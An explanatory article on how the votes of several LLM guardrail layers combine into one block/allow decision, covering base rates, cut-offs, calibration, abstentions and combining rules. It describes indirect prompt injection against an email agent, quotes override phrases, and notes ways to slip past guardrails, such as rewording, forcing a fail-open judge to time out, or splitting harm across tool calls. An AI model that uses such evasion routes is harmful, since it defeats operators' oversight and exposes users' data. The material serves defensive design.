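# Combining the votes of several AI guardrails into one decision: strict, balanced and permissive modes

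## What a set of guardrails decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

In an application built on a large language model, a guardrail is a filter that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or planned actions. Operators often run several of these filters, called guardrail layers or just layers, because each kind misses attacks that another can catch. A layer inspects a request, which here means a user's prompt, a text that the application has retrieved, an answer from the model, or a tool call (an instruction from the model to other software, such as a mail client). The layer's output amounts to a vote of allow, warn or block. A rule then combines the votes into one decision about the request. The layers and the rule together form a stack.

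A set of guardrails can make two kinds of error. It can let an attack through or block a legitimate request. How often it makes each error depends on the individual guardrails and on the rule that combines their votes.

### An email agent with four layers

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that reads a user's email, opens files and sends mail on the user's behalf. It sends meeting reminders and attaches summary documents, so it needs access to local files and permission to send mail. Those two permissions are also enough to mail private files to a stranger. An attacker can make this happen by changing what the agent does with the permissions it already has, without breaking into any software.

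The two attacks that matter here are prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is text containing instructions meant to override those of the operator or the user. It is indirect when the attacker plants the text in an email, file or web page that the agent will later read, in which case the user is the victim. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something that its training or its operator's rules forbid, and the attacker is usually the user.

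Suppose four layers monitor the agent. The one that needs the least computation is a set of pattern rules, which search a text for fixed words or regular expressions (templates that match a family of strings). Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a typical rule, which matches "ignore", "forget" or "disregard" followed somewhere by "instruction", "rule" or "previous". Such a check took well under a millisecond per message on their laptop, but an attacker can get past it by rewording the sentence. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a set of keyword and regular-expression rules that caught only 3.5% of the attacks in ordinary test data. The rules raised no false alarms on that data but flagged 22.9% of a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security.

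A prompt-injection classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how closely a text resembles an attack. It handles reworded attacks far better. Shire and Kim's strongest classifier caught 98.4% of attacks at a setting that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. It was less reliable on harmless text that looks like an attack. At the standard threshold, it flagged 31% of security-related prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. A simpler classifier in the same benchmark, based on word frequencies, gave a 72% probability of attack to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

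The third layer is a second language model acting as judge. AlignmentCheck, a judge released by Meta, receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and checks whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. This means it can catch an attack that contains no suspicious wording. It receives tool names and arguments but not the tools' outputs, so it has to infer a hijack from the agent's actions without seeing the injected text. Judges are also slow. In Gosmar and Dahl's tests, a local model took several seconds to inspect each message.

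The last guardrail is a tool-call policy check, which compares each call with written rules, such as a rule that mail may go only to addresses inside the company. The wording of the attack doesn't affect the check. It misses harm spread over several calls. Abaev and colleagues describe an attacker who gets an agent to export sensitive data to a temporary file and then mail that file, when each step is permissible alone. The check also misses actions that don't pass through it. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect, including network connections that the agent's code opens directly and background processes that outlive the call that started them. By their analysis, a check would miss five of the 15 routes from every placement they considered except the operating system's kernel.

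### Where the layers sit

A layer can check the user's input, retrieved text before it enters the model's context, a tool call before it runs, or the output before the user receives it. In the email agent, the pattern rules and the classifier inspect prompts and incoming mail, while the judge and the policy check inspect tool calls. The pattern rules can run again on the final answer to find account numbers and similar data.

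Some filters make sense only on input or only on output. According to Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work* (2026), the documentation of a commercial platform for running agents, prompt attack detection runs only on input, and the check on whether an answer is grounded in its source runs only on output. A filter's position also limits what a block can prevent. When Redpanda's gateway itself screens a streamed answer, it holds each batch of text until the guardrail allows it. If a later batch fails, the stream ends, but the user already has the earlier ones.

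Suppose an attacker posing as an accountant emails the user and asks, in polite, ordinary prose, for a copy of the latest contract. The user has asked the agent only to summarize the inbox, but the agent prepares to send the contract. The pattern rules find nothing in the email and vote allow. The classifier returns a middling score, which counts as a warn. The judge finds that the user didn't ask the agent to send the contract, and votes block. The policy check votes warn because the address is outside the company but not on any forbidden list.

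On another day, the accountant is real and emails to ask for the contract by noon. The user has told the agent to clear the inbox and deal with anything urgent. The guardrails could easily return the same four votes (allow, warn, block, warn). If the stack has no information beyond the votes, any combining rule will give the same decision for both requests, so the choice of rule only determines which of the two errors the stack makes.

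### Counting the errors

A stack's detection rate is the share of attacks it blocks, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it blocks. Its precision is the share of blocked requests that are attacks. The base rate is the share of all requests that are attacks. A request that goes through with a warning counts as not blocked.

Suppose a guardrail stack has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks.

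| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The detection rate comes from the top row alone and the false-positive rate from the row below it, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision comes from the "Blocked" column, which combines the two rows. Of the 1,094 blocked requests, 95 are attacks, so precision is about 9%. The stack blocks more than ten legitimate requests for every attack it stops.

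With *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

When attacks are rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, and precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising detection in the example from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead increases it to 49%. About half of all blocks are correct when the false-positive rate equals the base rate multiplied by the detection rate, which here is about one legitimate request in a thousand.

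Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here. The stack above is right 99.0% of the time, but a stack that blocks nothing, and so stops no attacks, is right 99.9% of the time.

An operator may accept low precision if a successful attack does far more harm than ten wrongly blocked requests. But the false-positive rate determines how often users' legitimate requests are blocked, and agents compound the effect because a single task can produce many requests. If a task produces twenty requests and errors are independent, a 1% false-positive rate interrupts about 18% of legitimate tasks. Real errors tend to cluster on certain users and subjects, which would lower the share of interrupted tasks but make those users' experience much worse.

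### Axelsson's argument

The arithmetic comes from intrusion detection, an older branch of computer security that watches computers for break-ins. Axelsson (1999) applied it there in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in August 2000. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

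Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations. It produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so two events in every 100,000 are hostile. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day against two true ones, and precision falls to about 2%. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

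Axelsson also expected an officer who sees mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. His evidence came from studies of power stations and other plants, because nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection. This concern applies to guardrails only where a human reviews the blocks. When a guardrail blocks requests automatically, a false alarm burdens the user rather than the officer. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's needless refusal by rephrasing, but a request blocked at the gateway never reaches the model.

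Axelsson acknowledged that the base rates were assumptions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the fallacy remained in effect and that it was still unclear what counts as a low false alarm rate.

Tests of AI guardrails show the same effect. Shire and Kim's strongest classifier scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, when about half of the test prompts were attacks. They calculated that its precision would be 89% if one request in ten were an attack, and 7% if one in a thousand were. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same effect with AlignmentCheck. Running on an open model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of benign ones on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack. If 2% of sessions were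 hijacked, fewer than one alert in ten would be correct. With the same prompt on a commercial model, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions but only 3.8% of benign ones, which would raise precision to 32% at the same hijacking rate.

That improvement did not hold on their other benchmark, AgentDrift, where the commercial model produced more false positives than the open one. A false-positive rate depends on both the layer and the traffic it checks. Abbasi and colleagues show this with a simple trained detector. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. The 31% that Shire and Kim report for security-related prompts likewise comes from prompts whose subject was chosen to provoke errors. A company that sells security software might see a similar rate, but a help desk for cooking recipes should expect a much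 lower one.

Precision measured in a published test is a poor guide to precision in a live system unless the two have a similar mix of requests, and usually they don't. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. An operator who wants figures for a particular application has to collect them from that application, for instance in log-only mode, which records what the guardrails would have blocked without blocking it.

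### What the combining rule changes

One of the open questions Axelsson listed for his field in 2000 was how to ensure that several security measures together protect at least as well as each would alone. For guardrails, another question is how many more legitimate requests the combination blocks.

Gosmar and Dahl's experiment shows how the rule for combining votes can affect both kinds of error. They tested pattern rules, a check on senders' behaviour and a judging model on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, flagged 43.4% of attacks and 2.2% of benign messages when judging alone. Flagging a message as soon as any one component did raised those figures to 55.2% and 11.6%. With the larger Gemma 4 12B as judge, the same change raised false positives from 11.4% to 16.8% and caught no additional attacks. Letting only the most precise rules act on their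 own, and leaving every other message to Gemma, did as well as Gemma alone.

On a test set that is half attacks, changing the rule for combining the layers' outputs caught 59 more attacks with Qwen3 and flagged 47 more benign messages. Attacks are much rarer among the 100,000 requests of the earlier table, so at the same rates the change would catch about 12 more attacks and flag some 9,400 more legitimate requests. Rates from synthetic messages may not carry over to live traffic, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. Still, the difference between the two results came only from the rule, since no layer was retrained or replaced. An operator sets this rule by choosing a strict, balanced or permissive mode.

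## Turning each filter's output into an allow, warn or block vote

A combining rule needs votes, but most layers produce something else. llm-fw, a firewall that runs on the user's machine and inspects traffic to language models, has at least five kinds of raw output. Its pattern rules give 40 points to an attempt to override earlier instructions and 20 to an attempt to give the model a new role, and a total of 50 blocks the request. A second stage reports the cosine similarity in meaning between a text and known injections, where 1 is the closest possible match. An optional classifier gives a score between 0 and 1, and an optional judge model answers "SAFE" or "MALICIOUS". A loop detector counts identical requests and stops the agent when the same one arrives more than three times in ten seconds.

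Forty points, a similarity of 0.85 and four repeats are in different units, and filters' scales don't all run in the same direction. Cloudflare's prompt-injection score runs from 1 to 99, with low numbers indicating a likely attack. The judge in LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* scores requests from 0 to 100, and low scores also fail. If an operator fed either score into a rule that treats high numbers as dangerous, the stack would block ordinary requests and let the clearest attacks through.

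Outputs with only two values are easier to convert than scores, because the operator only has to decide which vote a match should produce. A pattern that finds the company's secret keys in an outgoing email can count as a block, while one that finds "ignore the previous instructions" may count only as a warn, since legitimate email can contain the phrase. A judge's verdict converts the same way, and its reasons go into the log for whoever reviews the decision. A count needs two cut-offs, for instance a warn at the third identical request and a block at the fourth.

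### Why two scores of 0.8 can mean different risks

The meaning of a classifier's score depends on the texts the classifier was trained on, even though the score looks like a probability. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, all at the default cut-off of 0.5. Individual detectors flagged anywhere from none to more than 90% of the outputs. One detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message, "Password updated."

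Some guard models almost never produce intermediate scores such as 0.8, which leaves little for a warn vote to cover. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict and reports that 99.8% of the model's scores were zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, the model caught only about a tenth of the attacks it otherwise would.

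### Setting the two cut-offs

Each scoring layer needs a block cut-off and a lower warn cut-off. To set them, an operator first collects and labels legitimate requests and attacks from the intended workload. These samples have to be in the format the layer will receive in use. When Liu removed the field names from structured tool outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate barely changed. Cut-offs set on tidied-up text would therefore be wrong for a layer that receives raw records.

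To collect harmless tool outputs, Liu replayed the tool calls that correctly solve each benchmark task in an environment with no attack planted. He then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled every output that had changed as injected. An operator with a test environment could do the same with the application's own tools.

The next step is to plot each layer's scores for legitimate requests and for attacks. If the two groups overlap heavily, no cut-off will separate them. At its default cut-off, PIGuard caught about three quarters of the injected outputs on AgentDojo but also flagged a fifth of the harmless ones. At a cut-off that held false alarms to 1%, it caught 2.1% of the injected outputs. The best detector in the study, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% at the same limit. Shire and Kim also tried choosing cut-offs using the labels of their hardest harmless prompts, which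 no live system has, and still could not remove the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

The false-positive rate that the operator will tolerate determines the block cut-off. *PromptShield* (2025) finds the cut-off from a curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate at every cut-off. The tolerated rate for one layer has to be lower than the rate for the whole stack. In Splunk's guide *Implementing AI Guardrails*, Bhavsar recommends keeping the total false-positive rate for a chain of guardrails below 2%. With four layers, keeping each one below 0.5% would guarantee this, however their errors overlap.

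Suppose the operator of the email agent has 2,000 legitimate requests and 400 attacks, and uses half of each to set the classifier's cut-offs. Among the 1,000 legitimate requests, the fifth-highest score is 0.94 and the thirtieth-highest is 0.71. A block cut-off of 0.94 would give five of these requests (0.5%) a block vote, and a warn cut-off of 0.71 would give another 25 a warn vote. If 130 of the 200 attacks score at least 0.94 and another 40 score between the two cut-offs, the classifier votes block on 65% of attacks and warn on 20%.

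The right warn cut-off depends on what a warn vote triggers. At these rates, 100,000 legitimate requests would produce 2,500 warn votes. A judge model could probably handle that many, but a small review team could not.

The operator then tests both cut-offs on the other half of the data. Testing them on the requests used to set them would overstate the layer's accuracy, because the cut-offs partly fit chance features of that sample. Small counts also vary by chance. Even if the true false-positive rate is 0.5%, about 7% of tests on 1,000 legitimate requests will show nine or more false alarms. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 legitimate test requests with no false alarms.

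When labelled data are scarce, an operator can divide them into ten parts, choose a cut-off on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses this method to set thresholds for accepting a model's answers automatically. Rewordings of one attack should stay in the same part, or the test will contain near-copies of examples used to choose the cut-off. A cut-off that passes the test can still fail later when the traffic changes.

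A layer may need more than one pair of cut-offs. llm-fw lets operators set separate limits for tool results and documents, which an attacker can write without access to the application. In one example from its documentation, tool results are blocked at 35 points and documents at 40, instead of the default 50.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of attacks, so that 80% of the requests scoring 0.8 are attacks. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

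Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this error for nine guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers, and they regard anything above 10% as poor. The models tended to be overconfident. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were two of the strongest classifiers in a later comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of the best-calibrated model, whose average error was about 9%.

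Platt scaling corrects the scores after training with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

calibrated probability = σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b*)

Here *p* is the raw score, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) is its log-odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The operator fits *a* and *b* to labelled requests. Suppose classifier A is already calibrated, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and a score of 0.8 stays at 80%. Classifier B is overconfident, and the fit gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1.1. A score of 0.8 from B has log-odds of 1.39, which the formula turns into −0.41, or a probability of 40%. Even a score of 0.99 from B becomes 77%, slightly less than the 80% for a score of 0.8 from A.

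Isotonic regression lets the correction take any shape, as long as a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose 30 of the 100 requests scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 are attacks, but only 26 of the 100 scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 are. The method merges the two groups and assigns both a risk of 28%. This freedom makes it more likely to fit noise in a small sample. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, had only 60 examples for calibration. Isotonic regression did slightly better on one measure of error, but the developers chose Platt scaling because it had the lowest calibration error and was more stable.

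Neither method makes a layer better at telling attacks from legitimate requests, because neither reverses the order of the scores. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, warn that a badly calibrated model can rank attacks correctly and still leave many of them below the cut-off. This is a serious problem for an operator who keeps a default cut-off, but it matters much less when the cut-off is set from measured false positives, which already reflect the model's skewed scale. Calibration is more useful when a combining rule adds or compares scores from several layers.

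A calibrated probability is also accurate only when the base rate of attacks matches that of the data used to fit it. If half of the requests in that data were attacks, a calibrated 0.8 means odds of four to one that a request is an attack. In traffic where one request in a thousand is an attack, the same evidence gives odds of four to 999, or a probability of about 0.4%. The calibrated score would have to be 0.999 for an even chance of an attack in that traffic. An operator who knows the live base rate can correct for the difference by changing *b*.

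### What a warn vote can trigger

A warn vote is evidence. In the email agent, it means the classifier's score fell between 0.71 and 0.94. A warning on the user's screen is an action the application takes after the stack has combined the votes. Two warn votes might together block a request without anyone seeing a warning, and serious evidence might not lead to a block. When NEXUS finds exactly one critical violation in an agent's plan, it blocks the plan if a separate risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks for confirmation.

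Products often use the same word for a vote and an action. Kore.ai's *Safety and guardrails* lists "warn" as an action that a rule can trigger, alongside block, redact, escalate and others. In llm-fw, when the similarity stage returns "warn", the firewall logs and forwards the request, unless a judge is active. An operator connecting such a product to a stack needs to find out whether its "warn" is a vote that the combining rule can use or an action the product has already taken.

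The easiest response to a warn vote is to log it, which doesn't stop anything but gives the operator data for adjusting the cut-offs. Notifying the user takes little more work and is useful against indirect prompt injection, but in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker, who can use the notice to improve the next attempt.

A request for confirmation holds the action until a person answers. This could distinguish the two accountant emails, because the user knows whether the accountant is real. Archestra's *AI Tool Guardrails* describes a setting that requires the user's approval in chat before a tool runs and blocks the call if the agent is working without a person present. For an agent that runs overnight, every such warn would therefore become a block, and an operator should count it as a block when measuring false positives.

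Another option is to have a slower layer check the request too. In llm-fw, requests with a classifier score between 0.5 and 0.9 normally pass silently, but the operator can send them to the judge. The firewall can also run its judge in the background when the similarity stage returns a warn vote. The request then goes ahead without delay, so the judge can't stop it, but a "MALICIOUS" finding appears later on the operator's dashboard.

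The second opinion can also come from a person. Bhavsar suggests sending requests that score between 0.15 and 0.85 to human reviewers and using their corrections to improve the detectors. The number of requests sent for review depends on calibration. The reasoning model whose scores sat at zero or one would have almost none in that range. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy under which a guardrail decides only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes everything else to a person or a stronger model. Without the calibration step, the guardrail scored well on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer, so many more would have needed review.

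### When a layer gives no vote

A layer abstains when it doesn't apply to a request, when it fails or times out, or when it returns something the stack can't interpret. These cases need different treatment.

When the user types a question, the tool-call policy check has nothing to inspect, so it is normal for it to abstain. If a stack treated every missing vote as a failure and blocked the request, it would block every question. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), each check lists the event types it applies to, so the system can determine in advance which checks to run.

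Invalid output is harder to classify. idelchi's *Guardrail* (2026) documents a feature in which a second model labels tool calls and user messages as safe or unsafe. If the reply isn't in the required format, the software checks whether its opening word is "safe" or "unsafe", and it treats any other reply as unsafe. This prevents an attacker from getting past the second model by confusing it so that it gives a meaningless answer. But a model update that changes the reply format would look like a sudden increase in attacks.

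A guardrail can check only part of a long input and, in effect, abstain on the rest. Several detectors in Liu's study read only the beginning of a long text, in some cases the first 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). An allow vote based on those tokens is not evidence about the rest of the text. The operator should either split the text and check every part, or record that the guardrail left some of it unchecked.

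When a check times out or fails with an error, the stack can fail open, treating the missing vote as an allow, or fail closed, treating it as a block. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, the detection rate is 95% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Suppose a single layer makes the decisions and 0.5% of its checks time out at random.

| | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks blocked | Precision |
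|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No timeouts | 999 | 95.0 | 8.7% |
| Failing open | 994 | 94.5 | 8.7% |
| Failing closed | 1,494 | 95.0 | 6.0% |

Failing closed blocks 500 more legitimate requests than failing open and stops an average of 0.5 more attacks. If an agent makes twenty requests per task, failing closed would interrupt nearly one in ten legitimate tasks because of timeouts alone.

The comparison changes if timeouts aren't random. If the judge fails open, an attacker who discovers that a very long email makes it time out can disable it at will. Outages also come in blocks, so a 0.5% failure rate could mean that the layer is down for about seven minutes a day, during which the application either runs without that protection or stops.

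llm-fw fails closed by default, but the operator can change this. *Guardrail* fails closed when it is set to block unsafe content and open when it is set only to log it, and the operator can change either default. Bhavsar recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks and open for those that affect only the user's experience. He also recommends failing open, with an alert, when a check takes longer than 200 milliseconds. The two rules conflict for a safety-critical judge, which can take longer than that even when it works normally. Such a judge needs a longer time limit, and Kore.ai's platform has separate limits for local checks, model-based checks and language-model checks.

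However the operator treats an abstention, the log should record it and its cause separately from the decision that followed. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Bedrock Guardrails Policy* returns one error code when content violates a policy and, if fail-open is off, another when the check fails. A stack that fails open and logs each missing vote as an allow can hide a complete outage, because its logs will show a crashed judge as having no false alarms.

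Mixing the two also distorts the measured detection rate. A judge that catches 90% of attacks when it answers, but times out on a fifth of them, will appear to catch only 72%. The operator might then rewrite the judge's instructions when the judge needs a faster model or a longer time limit.

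## Rules for combining the votes

Once each layer has voted or abstained, the stack applies a rule to reach one decision. The right rule depends mostly on whether the layers test for the same hazard (a kind of harm, such as prompt injection or a leaked password). The table lists the common rules, and many stacks use more than one.

| Rule | Blocks a request when | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
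| Veto | any layer votes block | layers that test for different hazards | false positives add up |
| Unanimity | every layer votes block | responses that do serious harm if wrong, such as closing an account | an attack only has to get past one layer |
| Majority | more than half of the layers vote block | similar layers of similar quality | the majority can outvote a specialist |
| *k* of *n* | at least *k* of *n* layers vote block | similar layers, when the operator wants to choose the balance of errors | abstentions change the balance |
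| Most restrictive vote | any layer votes block; otherwise the strictest vote decides | stacks with actions between allow and block | several warnings count for no more than one |
| First match | the first policy that applies says block | written policies with exceptions | a misplaced exception cancels the policies below it |
| Weighted sum | the weights of the votes reach a threshold | layers of unequal, measured quality | wrong or outdated weights |
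| Cascade | a stage votes block and no earlier stage has cleared the request | stacks with a slow or expensive layer | later layers never check what an early one clears |

### Vetoes and vote counts

Suppose each of *n* layers votes block on a share *f* of legitimate requests. Each layer then leaves a legitimate request alone with probability 1 − *f*. If the layers' errors are independent, all *n* leave it alone with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Under a veto rule, one block vote is enough, so

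false-positive rate of a veto = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If five layers each wrongly flag 10% of legitimate requests and their mistakes are independent, the veto blocks 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of legitimate requests. Bhavsar gives the same figure for five guards with "90% accuracy", which treats that accuracy as a 10% false-positive rate and assumes independence. The figure could range from 10%, if all five layers made their mistakes on the same requests, to 50%, if no two layers made a mistake on the same request. Real layers often share mistakes, so the true figure will usually be below 41%. For independent layers with different rates, the formula is 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₙ).

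Replacing *f* with the layers' detection rate *d* gives the veto's detection rate, which also rises with every added layer. Unanimity lowers both rates, to *f*ⁿ and *d*ⁿ. Engineers who combine readings from several sensors call the veto an OR rule and unanimity an AND rule.

Between these extremes, the operator can require *k* block votes. The chance that exactly *j* of *n* independent layers vote block follows the binomial distribution, and adding up the cases from *k* to *n* gives

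false-positive rate of *k* of *n* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *f*ʲ · (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for *j* = *k*, …, *n*.

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* layers out of *n*. For five layers that each catch 70% of attacks and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate requests, the formula gives these results.

| Block votes required | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (veto) | 99.8% | 41.0% |
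| 2 | 96.9% | 8.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 83.7% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.05% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 16.8% | 0.001% |

Requiring a second vote removes four fifths of the false positives and lowers the detection rate by less than three percentage points. The rates in the detection column are probably too high, because they are also based on the assumption that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely to get past the next.

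*Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* traces the study of majority voting to Condorcet's eighteenth-century model of a jury whose members judge independently. Such a jury improves on its members only if each is right more than half the time, but a guardrail with a very low false-positive rate may catch fewer than half of all attacks. If five independent layers each catch 40% of attacks, a majority vote would catch only 32%.

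Abstentions also cause problems for vote counts. If one of the five layers in the table stops working and the operator still requires three votes, detection falls from 83.7% to 65.2%. Lowering the requirement to two of four raises detection to 91.6% but also raises false positives from 0.9% to 5.2%. An operator who uses *k* of *n* should decide in advance what *k* will be when a layer is missing.

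### Warn votes and abstentions

When votes have more than two values, such as allow, warn and block, the simplest rule is to take the most restrictive vote. *MAS-Guard* uses this rule with four outcomes, from most to least restrictive: block, user confirmation, reflection and allow. Reflection lets the event go ahead but gives the agent feedback so it can correct its course.

Each check in MAS-Guard reports only whether it found a violation, and a policy written by the operator maps each violation to one of the outcomes. The developers chose a fixed order because it makes the result predictable and needs no further model to weigh the verdicts. The order also suits their checks, which each look for a different problem: injected instructions in the user's messages, injected instructions in tool results, and sensitive tool calls that the user didn't intend.

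Across three agent models, MAS-Guard cut the overall attack success rate by 71.5–86.3%. On harmless tasks, the success rate of guarded agents was either within the margin of error of the rate for unguarded agents or higher. These results are for the whole system, so an operator can't tell from them how much the ordering contributed.

When the combiner takes the most restrictive vote, five warn votes lead to the same decision as one, so weak evidence never adds up. The following combiner fixes this with a threshold for warn votes. It also uses a veto for block votes and handles the two main kinds of abstention differently.

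```
combine(results, warning_threshold):
    blocks = 0
    warns = 0
    for each (layer, result) in results:
        log(layer, result)
        if result is NOT_APPLICABLE:
            continue
        if result is FAILED:
            result = layer.vote_on_failure   # allow, warn or block
        if result is BLOCK:
            blocks = blocks + 1
        if result is WARN:
            warns = warns + 1
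    if blocks >= 1:
        return BLOCK
    if warns >= warning_threshold:
        return BLOCK
    if warns >= 1:
        return ALLOW_WITH_WARNING
    return ALLOW
```

For the accountant's email, the four layers vote allow, warn, block and warn, so the combiner blocks the request. Suppose the judge times out instead of voting block, and the operator has set it to vote warn when it fails. The request then has three warn votes. The combiner would block it if the warning threshold were three, and let it through with a warning if the threshold were four. The threshold is one of the settings that strict, balanced and permissive modes change.

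The combiner reads every result before it returns a decision, even though one block vote is enough to decide the outcome. Stopping early saves time but leaves gaps in the log. Web firewalls, which inspect traffic to websites, involve the same choice. *Anomaly Scoring*, from the documentation of Core Rule Set, a widely used set of firewall rules, describes an optional setting that can block a request after checking only its headers, so the firewall never inspects the body. If the operator later fixes a false positive in the header rules, the same request can then trigger previously unseen false positives in the body rules.

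### Precedents in access control

Software that controls access to files and services also has to resolve conflicts between rules. The standards organisation OASIS publishes XACML, a language for writing such rules. Version 3.0 defines several combining algorithms, and ITU-T's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) keeps them.

Under deny-overrides, one Deny is enough to refuse access, whatever the other rules return. The algorithm skips any rule that returns NotApplicable. A rule that fails returns Indeterminate, with a label showing whether it could have returned Deny, Permit or either. If a rule that might have denied access fails while another permits it, the result is Indeterminate. The software that requested the decision then has to handle that result, which records that something failed.

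OASIS also defines two algorithms that always return either permit or deny. Permit-unless-deny fails open, because it permits everything that no rule denies. Deny-unless-permit refuses everything that no rule permits, including requests for which every rule failed. The combiner above returns ALLOW when no layer applies, as permit-unless-deny would. An operator who expects at least one layer to vote on every tool call should treat a call with no votes as an error.

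Under permit-overrides, a single Permit is enough to grant access. This works in access control because a Permit means someone wrote a rule granting access. A guardrail's allow vote usually means only that it found nothing wrong. If the email agent used permit-overrides, the allow vote from the pattern rules would override the judge's block vote, and the agent would send the contract. The algorithm is safe only for deliberate grants, such as an exception the security team has approved for one tool and one recipient.

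XACML's first-applicable algorithm checks the rules in their listed order and returns the first Permit or Deny. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar first-match rule in SEAgent, a system that controls which tools an AI agent may call. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases. Each policy specifies a path through that graph and an action (allow, deny or ask the user). One policy denies sending an email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data.

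SEAgent sorts its policies from most to least specific and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call. This handles exceptions well, because a narrow policy can permit one case of what a broad policy forbids. No attack succeeded in Ji and colleagues' benchmark tests, but they had written the test policies with the same kinds of attack in mind.

Under first match, an exception can override a policy that should have applied. When SEAgent asks the user about a call, the user can choose to always allow that pattern. SEAgent then writes a new allow policy for the exact path and gives it priority. If the user does this for a legitimate email, a later attack that follows the same path could get through, even if a broader policy forbids it.

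### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives each vote a number and blocks the request when the total reaches a threshold. The Core Rule Set, a project of the web-security organisation OWASP, has used this method for years and calls it anomaly scoring. A matching rule only adds to the total: 5 points if its severity is critical, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. By default, the firewall blocks a request at 5 points and a response at 4.

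With these numbers, one critical match is enough to block a request, while a warning blocks it only together with another match. Giving a guardrail's block vote 5 points and its warn vote 3 would produce the same decisions as the combiner above when its warning threshold is two.

Raising the threshold can reduce false positives, but it weakens some protections far more than others. The Core Rule Set has more than 50 rules for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web request, so one real attempt can easily score 15 or 20 points. A rare attack on the web protocol might match a single rule and score 5. A threshold of 10 would stop the first attack and miss the second, even if both are equally dangerous, because the total depends partly on how many rules exist for each kind of attack.

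The project therefore recommends keeping the threshold for requests at 5 and raising it only temporarily. It criticises firewall vendors, including Cloudflare, for setting much higher defaults. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60 for these rules, with 40 as the default. At the Core Rule Set's own default scores, a request would need eight critical matches to reach 40.
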